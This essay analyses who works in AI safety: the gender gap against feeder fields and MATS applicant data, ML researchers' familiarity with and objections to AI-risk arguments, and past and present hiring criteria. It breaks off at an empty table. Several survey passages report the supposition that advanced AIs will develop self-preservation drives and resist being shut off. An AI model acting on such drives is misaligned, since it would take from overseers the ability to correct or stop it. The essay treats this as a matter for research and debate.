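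### How much of the gender gap comes from the feeder fields?

Men outnumber women in most of the subjects that alignment researchers study, so part of the gender gap in AE Studio's sample must have arisen before people chose careers in AI safety. Women earned about 23% of computer science bachelor's degrees at California's four-year colleges in 2022–23, up from nearly 16% in 2009–10 (CalMatters, 2025). They earned a record 27% of American physics bachelor's degrees in 2024–25, according to WIA Report's *Percentage of Women Among Physics Bachelor's Degree Awards at an All-Time High* (2026).

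The AI workforce is also mostly male. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* describes a study of 27 countries in which women held 26% of new AI jobs in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights Saudi Arabia, Australia and Canada for their relatively high shares of women among AI researchers and developers, but even there the share is only about 30%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Diversity Report*, which covers findings from 2021, reports that women made up under 19% of new PhDs in AI and computer science in North America.

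We can measure the remaining gap by dividing the ratio of men to women in AE Studio's sample by the ratio in each of these groups. A result of 1 would mean that the feeder field accounts for the whole gap, while a result of 2 would mean that men from that field were twice as likely as women from it to be in the sample. The table shows the results for both readings of AE Studio's figures.

| Comparison group | Women | Men per woman | Remaining ratio if men outnumber women 9 to 1 | Remaining ratio if 84% are men and the rest women |
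|---|---|---|---|---|
| US physics bachelor's degrees, 2024–25 | 27% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| New AI jobs in 27 countries, 2025 | 26% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| California computer science bachelor's degrees, 2022–23 | 23% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| North American AI and computer science PhDs, 2021 report | 19% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Women are about half of the population, 23% of computer science graduates and, on the nine-to-one reading, 10% of the men and women in the sample. The gender gap among computer science graduates then accounts for 27 of the 40 percentage points between 50% and 10%, which leaves about a third of the gap. On the other reading, about a fifth is left. The step after graduation looks larger in ratios, because the nine-to-one ratio of men to women is the product of a factor of 3.3 that arose by graduation and a factor of 2.7 that arose afterwards.

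The 2022–23 graduates are also a little too recent for the comparison. Most of AE Studio's researchers were under 30 in 2024, so many of them probably graduated when women earned closer to 20% of computer science degrees. With that baseline, the remaining ratio is about 2.3 on one reading and 1.3 on the other. A random sample of 125 people from a field with 20% women would contain about 25 women. Chance could easily produce a count of 20 but would be very unlikely to produce one as low as 12.

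However, AE Studio's sample was not random. Men outnumbered women by about seven to one among respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census, so a survey advertised on LessWrong could easily produce a ratio close to nine to one regardless of the ratio in the field as a whole. I put more weight on records that don't depend on who reads a forum.

### Who is applying now

The most useful later figures come from applications to MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per round with mentors in AI safety. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports how many men, women and non-binary people completed an application in each of four rounds, and how many of them met the mentors' standard. The last of these rounds ran in summer 2026.

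| Round | Applicants who gave their gender | Women among them | Men who met the standard | Women who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The share of women among applicants rose in every round. By the tenth round it was higher than in any of the feeder groups above, so the remaining gap had disappeared among MATS applicants. Selection hardly changed the share of women, since 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the standard over the four rounds, a difference well within the range of chance. In the tenth round, women made up 28% of those who met it.

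The 28% figure may not match the share of women among new alignment researchers, because MATS also takes people who work on policy, and its applicants' interests differ by gender. In a comment on AE Studio's results, a MATS representative wrote that among applicants to two earlier rounds, AI governance was the most female-dominated interest and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, was the most male-dominated. The share of women among technical applicants is therefore probably lower than 28%. The analysis also leaves out incomplete applications and people who did not give their gender, so it covers only 1,373 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to the tenth round.

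Still, the change since AE Studio's survey looks real. The same representative said that men outnumbered women by 4.6 to one among applicants for winter 2023–24, and by 2.1 to one among applicants for the tenth round. Among mentors in winter 2023–24, the ratio was 12 to one. Most mentors entered the field earlier, so a survey of established researchers would probably find a much smaller share of women than a survey of applicants.

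The established group will become more balanced if the new women stay as long as the new men. They may not, since attendance records from EA events in London show that women were less likely to return. To find out whether women stay in AI safety as long as men, MATS would need to track how many of its male and female fellows are still in the field several years later.

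## What AI researchers outside the community know and object to

People who apply to MATS or answer LessWrong surveys have already decided that AI safety deserves their time. Most AI researchers have not, although many have the technical skills the field needs. Some may never have come across the arguments for catastrophic risk, and others may have considered them and disagreed. Researchers might also stay away because taking the subject seriously would hurt their careers, or because they dislike the people who promote it.

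These explanations predict different things. If the main barrier is unfamiliarity, teaching researchers the arguments should make them more concerned about AI risk. If it is disagreement, researchers who know the arguments well should still reject them. Researchers who fear for their careers should be more concerned than their choice of work suggests, and those who dislike the community should respond better when someone outside it makes the same case.

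### What researchers have heard of

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Each argument persuaded 55 of the 97 for at least part of the conversation.

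Thirty of the people who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment. That was about half of those new to the term, and people who already knew it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. So quite a few researchers were uninvolved in 2022 partly because nobody had explained the problem to them. But some may have agreed out of politeness, because the person they were talking to clearly took the danger seriously.

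Severin Field measured familiarity in more detail in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI-safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table leaves out two machine-learning ideas that almost everyone knew.

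| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (AIs with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |
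| Empirical risk minimisation (machine learning) | 43% | – |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | 41% | – |

Field's abstract overstates respondents' ignorance by giving 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About two in five also had little or no knowledge of standard machine-learning concepts from their own field, so their unfamiliarity with safety terms is less striking. Most respondents barely knew the term, but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

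### Tools and agents

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two sets. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

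The table covers six of the statements. It gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each, then each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
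| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn the AI off. They may therefore disagree more about whether people could stay in control of such a system than about whether it would resist. The safety researchers' averages are very rough, however. The percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 answers, which would make only about eight of the respondents safety researchers.

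These are also clusters of beliefs, and the people who hold them divide less neatly. If 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. Much the same correlations would appear whether people fell into two opposing camps or were spread along a single scale from unconcerned to very concerned, with most somewhere in the middle.

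### Does learning about the risk cause concern?

In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

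But the correlation does not show that learning causes concern. Someone already worried has good reason to read about AI safety, and someone who finds the first article silly has little reason to read another. Either tendency would produce the correlation even if the reading never changed anyone's mind. For the same reason, the views of people who have studied the arguments are weaker evidence for those arguments than they may seem.

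The safety researchers in the sample make the problem worse, because they need the vocabulary for their jobs and probably chose those jobs out of concern about AI. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought people can always turn the AI off. If all eight safety researchers were among the 26, the four must have come from the other 18, because the safety researchers' average answer of 1.29 on that statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. Agreement among those 18 is then 22%, and the gap with less familiar respondents shrinks from 26 percentage points to 19. With only 18 people in one group, chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

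Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Each respondent read a short, randomly assigned passage. Three of the four passages warned about dangerous technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the effects were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that a few minutes of reading won't convince many sceptics.

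A much larger survey gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity explains low concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

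Medians can hide differences, especially when many people give the same round number. In the 2022 round of that survey, researchers who had thought more about the subject were more likely to put the risk at 5% or higher. Still, the 2023 result makes it hard to argue that researchers who haven't studied the question assume the risk is zero.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) looks more directly at people changing their minds, comparing the answers 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions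 at the end.

Survey respondents twice estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range.

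| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. (One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The fall in self-described experts' estimates comes from only two people. Before the event, however, estimates were not significantly related to how much people had heard. This differs from Field's result, perhaps because people who knew the arguments well and had dismissed them were unlikely to attend this talk.

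The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The results are therefore weak evidence of how sceptical AI researchers would respond.

There was also no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates just because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, and others may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to the speaker. The survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. A comparison audience that heard a talk by a critic, or one on an unrelated subject, would have helped separate these effects. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left early because the talk irritated them, the matched answers would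 overstate its effect.

Soares publicly argues for the view that the survey measured, and he was both the speaker and one of the two people who reported the results. The figures may still be right, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. But a replication by people with no stake in the answer would be more convincing, especially if it asked the audience again a few months later.

Gates followed up with the interviewees after five or six months. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it, so the effect wasn't necessarily greater concern.

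### What researchers worry about instead

Many researchers know the arguments and have specific objections. In Gates's interviews, some expected engineers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI, or catch them in testing before release. Others said nobody would give an AI an objective that made it resist being shut off, or that human oversight would prevent trouble. Some pointed out that people's goals also conflict, and society copes. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. About a fifth thought humanity would never build AGI, usually because they couldn't see it emerging from the methods of the time.

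*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group. In June and July 2024, the team invited about 99,500 researchers who had recently published AI papers and received 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

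| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful people dominate the public debate and focus it on extreme promises and threats much more than most researchers would. They found that researchers' top three concerns, chosen from a list of possible harms, were the same as the British public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers were more optimistic overall, with 9% saying that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work with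 researchers on the harms that already concern people, rather than speculate about future ones.

They make a good case that most researchers worry more about other things than extinction. But the 3.4% figure depends partly on how they sorted the answers. Their example of an answer about disempowerment describes humans losing control as AI becomes more capable, which many people in AI safety would call an existential risk. Adding the last four rows of the table gives 10.4%, about the same as the figure for malicious use. That is an upper limit, because one answer could count in several categories and some worries about alignment have nothing to do with extinction.

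Respondents could also name only one main worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The survey's results are therefore compatible with the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found, and with the 77% in Field's survey who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The people who dominate the debate could also be right about the danger even if they are unrepresentative.

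The two large surveys' organisers have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that 15% of the people it invited responded, compared with 4% for the O'Donovan survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. AI Impacts also paid its respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation, so whether people responded should have depended less on their interest in the subject.

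Expectations about AI's progress explain some of the differences in worry. Just over half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. Objections that AGI is impossible or very distant were much easier to defend in 2022 or 2024 than in late 2026, so these surveys probably overstate how many researchers still hold them.

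### Is it the message or the messenger?

Researchers may also dislike how the AI-safety community argues. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. They least liked essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which are popular among effective altruists. They often complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, focused too much on fear and existential risk, and offered too little empirical evidence.

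These preferences could reflect a dislike of the community's style, but readers of the results suggested that the researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's series because agreeing with it meant accepting less. The four-post series discusses AI risk only in part of its last post and barely mentions alignment. If this explanation is right, the researchers disagreed with the message, and a change of tone wouldn't help much. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it changed their minds.

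Another reader proposed showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, so that a respected machine-learning researcher appeared to have written the unpopular ones. If the ratings rose, the low ratings would be partly due to who wrote the texts. Gates thought status probably did matter but doubted there would be the time, money or access to researchers to run the test. Gates's own talk is a partial counterexample, since it did well even though Gates is not an AI researcher and the talk was entirely about alignment and existential risk.

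Some researchers avoid anything they associate with the community. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, so his refusal reflects disagreement as much as dislike. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of people who don't respond might stay away because of their opinions, but doubts that the real share is so high.

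### The cost to a career

A researcher can accept the arguments, have nothing against the people who make them, and still not want to change fields. Gates asked some of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who responded, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or that the problem wasn't theirs to solve.

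Among the 50 people who answered both questions, about a third of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, as were about a third of those who rejected it. This comparison is somewhat skewed, because Gates tended not to ask about interest when someone had firmly rejected the arguments. Twelve people later reported doing something new in their work as a result of the interview, but none of them were among the 13 who had been potentially interested in alignment research. All twelve had either said no to it or not answered the question.

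Changing fields can also damage a researcher's reputation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that speeds up its own development. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading AI company said that people at universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Researchers at such companies said that their leaders encouraged these discussions.

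This evidence that speaking up harms careers is suggestive but thin. It consists of a few remarks about what might happen, and the one about funding came from someone who was not working in academia and may never have done so. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts from MATS. Academics also have reasons for scepticism unrelated to fear. They pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and some participants noted that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. The personal difficulty Bengio described, of doubting the value of one's life's work, would apply in either place.

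Some company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading AI companies. If this is common, university departments will become more sceptical without anyone there changing their mind, much as in Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling. Surveys that mainly sample academics, such as O'Donovan and colleagues', would then understate concern among AI researchers as a whole. Agreement inside the companies would also be weaker evidence, because people who already believed in rapid progress chose to work there.

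Raising these subjects has probably become less risky since the interviews. According to Field and colleagues, ICML's 2026 programme included a workshop on self-improving AI. More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher who holds that view has less reason than before to expect ridicule from colleagues, though they may still prefer to keep their current job.

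## Hiring criteria: what organisations have looked for

Researchers who decide to work on AI safety still have to persuade an employer to hire them. Recruiting documents show what kind of person an organisation wanted, or at least said it wanted. They are weaker evidence of whom it hired, because managers may follow criteria they never wrote down. They also reach many people who never apply, and can change what those people think of the organisation.

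### A page meant to scare people away

Around 2003, Yudkowsky wrote a page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" for people who hoped to join the Singularity Institute's future programming team. (A seed AI is one that can improve its own design.) He warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses". He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't hold one against a candidate forever. He admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away, and he thought the people he would eventually hire needed only a hint.

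In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), the effective altruist Jeff Kaufman describes a machine-learning researcher whose strong dislike of Yudkowsky extended to everything associated with him, including effective altruism. As an example, the researcher pointed to the seed AI page, which they thought was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman at first took the page for a parody. When Kaufman asked about it, Yudkowsky compared it to a scientist's outdated paper rather than something he would retract.

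Yudkowsky wrote the page to fill a handful of jobs and might not have wanted to hire this researcher anyway, but about 14 years later it was still harming the movement's reputation. This is only one person's reaction, and a different job page might not have changed it, since the researcher also disliked one of Yudkowsky's more academic papers.

The seed AI page also put off some sympathetic readers. In late 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* on LessWrong. Several people replied that the page had discouraged or annoyed them. One had thought after reading it that the institute only had a use for donors and programmers. Yudkowsky answered that the page described the team that would eventually build the AI, and that people could work for the institute in other ways. He agreed that the page needed updating.

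Salamon took the opposite approach. She asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Management experience, social skills and being different from the typical LessWrong user counted in an applicant's favour. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to contact the institute because they doubted they were good enough, and she urged such people to get in touch and let the institute decide. A software developer from Sweden who had attended the previous summer's programme had shared this doubt and regretted waiting so long to make contact.

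Salamon reasoned that losing a capable applicant would be much worse than having to read an extra application. A frightening advertisement also selects for confidence, which may have little to do with ability. The same problem could persist today, since effective altruists overestimate how much their peers value intelligence. However, Salamon's call would also have been harder to accept for people with rent to pay or a family to support, because the institute covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but paid no other stipend.

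### Six criteria at once

*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, lists six main criteria for the people the institute would need to build "Friendly AI", meaning superintelligent AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. The table adds made-up pass rates, applied to a starting pool of ten million people with technical degrees.

| Criterion | Muehlhauser's reason | Pass rate | People left |
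|---|---|---|---|
| Maths at the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Trustworthy | Leaked designs could help less careful developers | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| Altruistic | The fate of humanity might be in their hands | 1 in 5 | 1,000 |
| Hard-working and determined | The problem is very difficult | 1 in 4 | 250 |
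| Deeply committed to reducing AI risk | Google or a hedge fund might otherwise lure them away | 1 in 100 | 2.5 |
| Unusually rational | To avoid philosophical confusion and work well together | 1 in 5 | 0.5 |

On these figures, the institute should expect to find 0.5 people who meet all its criteria. Only 1 person in 200 would pass the four criteria other than maths and commitment, so together those four shrink the pool more than commitment does, although maths and commitment look more demanding.

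Muehlhauser wrote that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0", especially because of the commitment criterion, so the institute would have to create them. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest of the criteria to change, so he proposed starting with people who had it and teaching them about AI risk and rationality. From the few who became deeply committed, the institute would choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined and try them out for three months.

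If the institute reached 1,000 of the 10,000 gifted mathematicians, about 25 of them would be trustworthy, altruistic and hard-working. Without training, the expected number who met all six criteria would be 0.05. If training raised the share who were committed from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and doubled the share who were unusually rational, the expected number would rise twentyfold, but only to one recruit from a programme for 1,000 people.

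The multiplication assumes the traits are independent. The pool is larger than the table suggests if, for example, altruistic people are more likely to commit themselves to reducing AI risk, and smaller if two of the criteria conflict.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's plan thought that some of these criteria conflicted. They argued that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about ethics and so might not count as "altruistic". Such a person would probably consider AI risk the best thing to work on, but would be ready to change their mind given new evidence. An institute that insisted on deep commitment might therefore turn away some of its most rational candidates.

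This objection is strongest if commitment means certainty about AI risk. But Muehlhauser said he worried that people might leave for a better-paid job and take dangerous knowledge with them. Someone can keep a secret and turn down a higher salary while remaining open to evidence. Still, an interviewer may struggle to tell this kind of commitment from certainty, and a candidate who expresses no doubts may well seem more committed.

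Other commenters objected to the olympiad standard because talented people may never enter, and those who do well often have families or teachers who can help them. Contest problems also differ from research, which takes years to learn. One gold medallist had hardly used advanced maths since university. Muehlhauser replied that he had meant medal-winning ability rather than an actual medal, and asked for better predictors. Someone suggested original research, but few young people have done any, and a student's success may owe a lot to their adviser.

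A medallist who helped with the institute's recruiting gave the best defence of contests. He said that most people with the necessary ability have no medal, but that a medal is less likely to be a false positive than almost any other sign of talent available before a research career begins. It is therefore reasonable to use contests to find some good candidates, but not to reject people because they have no medal.

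The plan also required every member to have all six traits, although a team could divide some of them among its members. A young mathematician pointed out that new theories need a few people with original ideas and many more who can develop them, so the institute could accept more average mathematicians who met the other criteria. Another reader suggested giving outsiders grants to solve specific mathematical problems, which would require neither training in rationality nor commitment to the cause. A third asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes if the team had only one philosopher.

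### Hiring for shared values

Many organisations in effective altruism and AI safety have since looked for people who are "value-aligned", meaning roughly that they share the organisation's goals. Muehlhauser's reasons apply to any employer whose staff handle dangerous information or could earn more elsewhere. Shared goals also save time, because colleagues don't have to keep debating why the work matters. Some jobs also require judgement about what would reduce the risk. A former head of an AI-safety group in Australia and New Zealand argued that an accountant might do well without this, but that an employer who hired other staff without it would have to limit how far it promoted them.

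Carla Zoe Cremer, who had observed effective altruism from the inside since 2015, objected in 2020 that its central organisations used the term “value-alignment” without defining it. She thought it meant agreement with a whole set of views, methods and habits. She argued that leaders would hire and fund people who thought like them, and that some of those people would later choose the next recruits. She also argued that because the community admired intelligence so much, members who doubted a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of seeming slow, which would make mistakes harder to notice. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* likewise argues that the term usually means accepting an orthodoxy, and rarely just dedication to doing good.

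Cremer pointed to surveys in which 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers. This similarity among members need not come from hiring, because consequentialists have an obvious reason to join a movement devoted to doing the most good. More worryingly, she reported that other members shared her concerns in private but would not voice them publicly for fear of losing respect or funding. She acknowledged that her evidence came mainly from personal experience and that a group with too little in common can also fail.

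Employers have a stronger case for requiring shared goals than shared opinions. Muehlhauser's reasons only require that employees want to prevent a catastrophe and can keep a secret, even if they think the catastrophe is unlikely or the employer's plan is mistaken. Cremer's objection applies most clearly when employers also expect agreement on those questions.

Interviews suggest that employers often miss this distinction. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports that some employers hiring for operations, management and similar jobs put commitment first because they thought new staff could learn about the field later. Others put competence first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown commitment. The interviewers suspected that managers sometimes mistook a lack of background knowledge for a lack of commitment.

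In a follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, five people on the hiring side independently described questions about values that instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they knew its vocabulary. If 80% of suitable insiders and 40% of suitable outsiders passed such questions, the ratio of insiders to outsiders among suitable candidates would double, even if both groups cared equally about the problem.

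### Could money bring in eminent outsiders?

Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody could pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses", people who have already done brilliant work in other fields, and expect great alignment work from them.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons. Such people made their names in fields where they could quickly find out whether an idea worked, and might do less well without that feedback. They had also chosen fields where others would recognise their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. And they probably lacked a rare ability to notice deadly problems unprompted, which he said he didn't understand well enough to teach. He added that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He conceded that talented people who were young, interested and well read had better chances, but he had more hope for large rewards paid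 after someone had produced good work.

In a separate online discussion, someone suggested hiring Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Yudkowsky replied that his institute would "absolutely pay him" if he wanted to work on the problem. But advisers had always told Yudkowsky that money couldn't interest people like Tao in a problem they didn't already care about, and the institute had found this true of university professors.

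Other participants were not convinced. One thought that mathematicians as good as Tao might differ from ordinary professors, and noted that John von Neumann had done contract work for very large sums. Effective altruists had plenty of money at the time, so they could have tried making an offer. Another suspected that nobody had properly explained the problem to Tao. A third pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he had talked to Tao about the world's best mathematicians turning to AI safety as the technology became more dangerous.

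Yudkowsky's argument about feedback is somewhat convincing for the theoretical work his institute pursued. It applies less to experiments on existing AI models, which now make up much of the field and give researchers quicker results. He would probably answer that success with today's models is weak evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave.

Yudkowsky's demand that people notice the danger unprompted is harder to defend. Bengio needed both Russell's arguments and the evidence of ChatGPT to see the danger, and it isn't clear why that should make him worse at alignment research. People disagree about which research is good, so no one can yet check whether the ability Yudkowsky describes predicts good research. As a hiring criterion, it would mainly select people who agreed with him early. The demand also undermines the 2012 plan, which assumed that mathematical talent was scarce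 and that the institute could teach much of the rest.

### How newcomers reach employers

The AI safety field has mostly drawn recruits in gradually. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums on the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads research from the forums in their spare time.

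Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview on the Overthink podcast (*Episode 101*) that people drawn to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or maths, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same blogs and few books, including Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. A student who follows this path learns the vocabulary and meets the people that will later help them get a job. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone will come to think alike.

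Ahmed and colleagues describe how people enter the field but do not measure how many take each route. They started with projects supported by Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which would tend to over-represent people with ties to effective altruism. Other academic fields also have standard textbooks and rely on reputation, so comparing AI safety with one of them would help show whether it is unusual.

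The routes into the field have multiplied since. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists career advice, conferences, university groups, shared offices, podcasts and videos. Many of these have the same funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one of its grantmakers names MATS, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university groups and the training organisation BlueDot Impact among its grantees. If Coefficient Giving misjudged what kind of person the field needed, the mistake could affect several routes at once.

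### What programmes and employers ask for now

Training programmes now describe their ideal applicants in much more ordinary terms than the Singularity Institute did. The table compares the Institute's later texts with two from 2026.

| Text | Ability | Motivation | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
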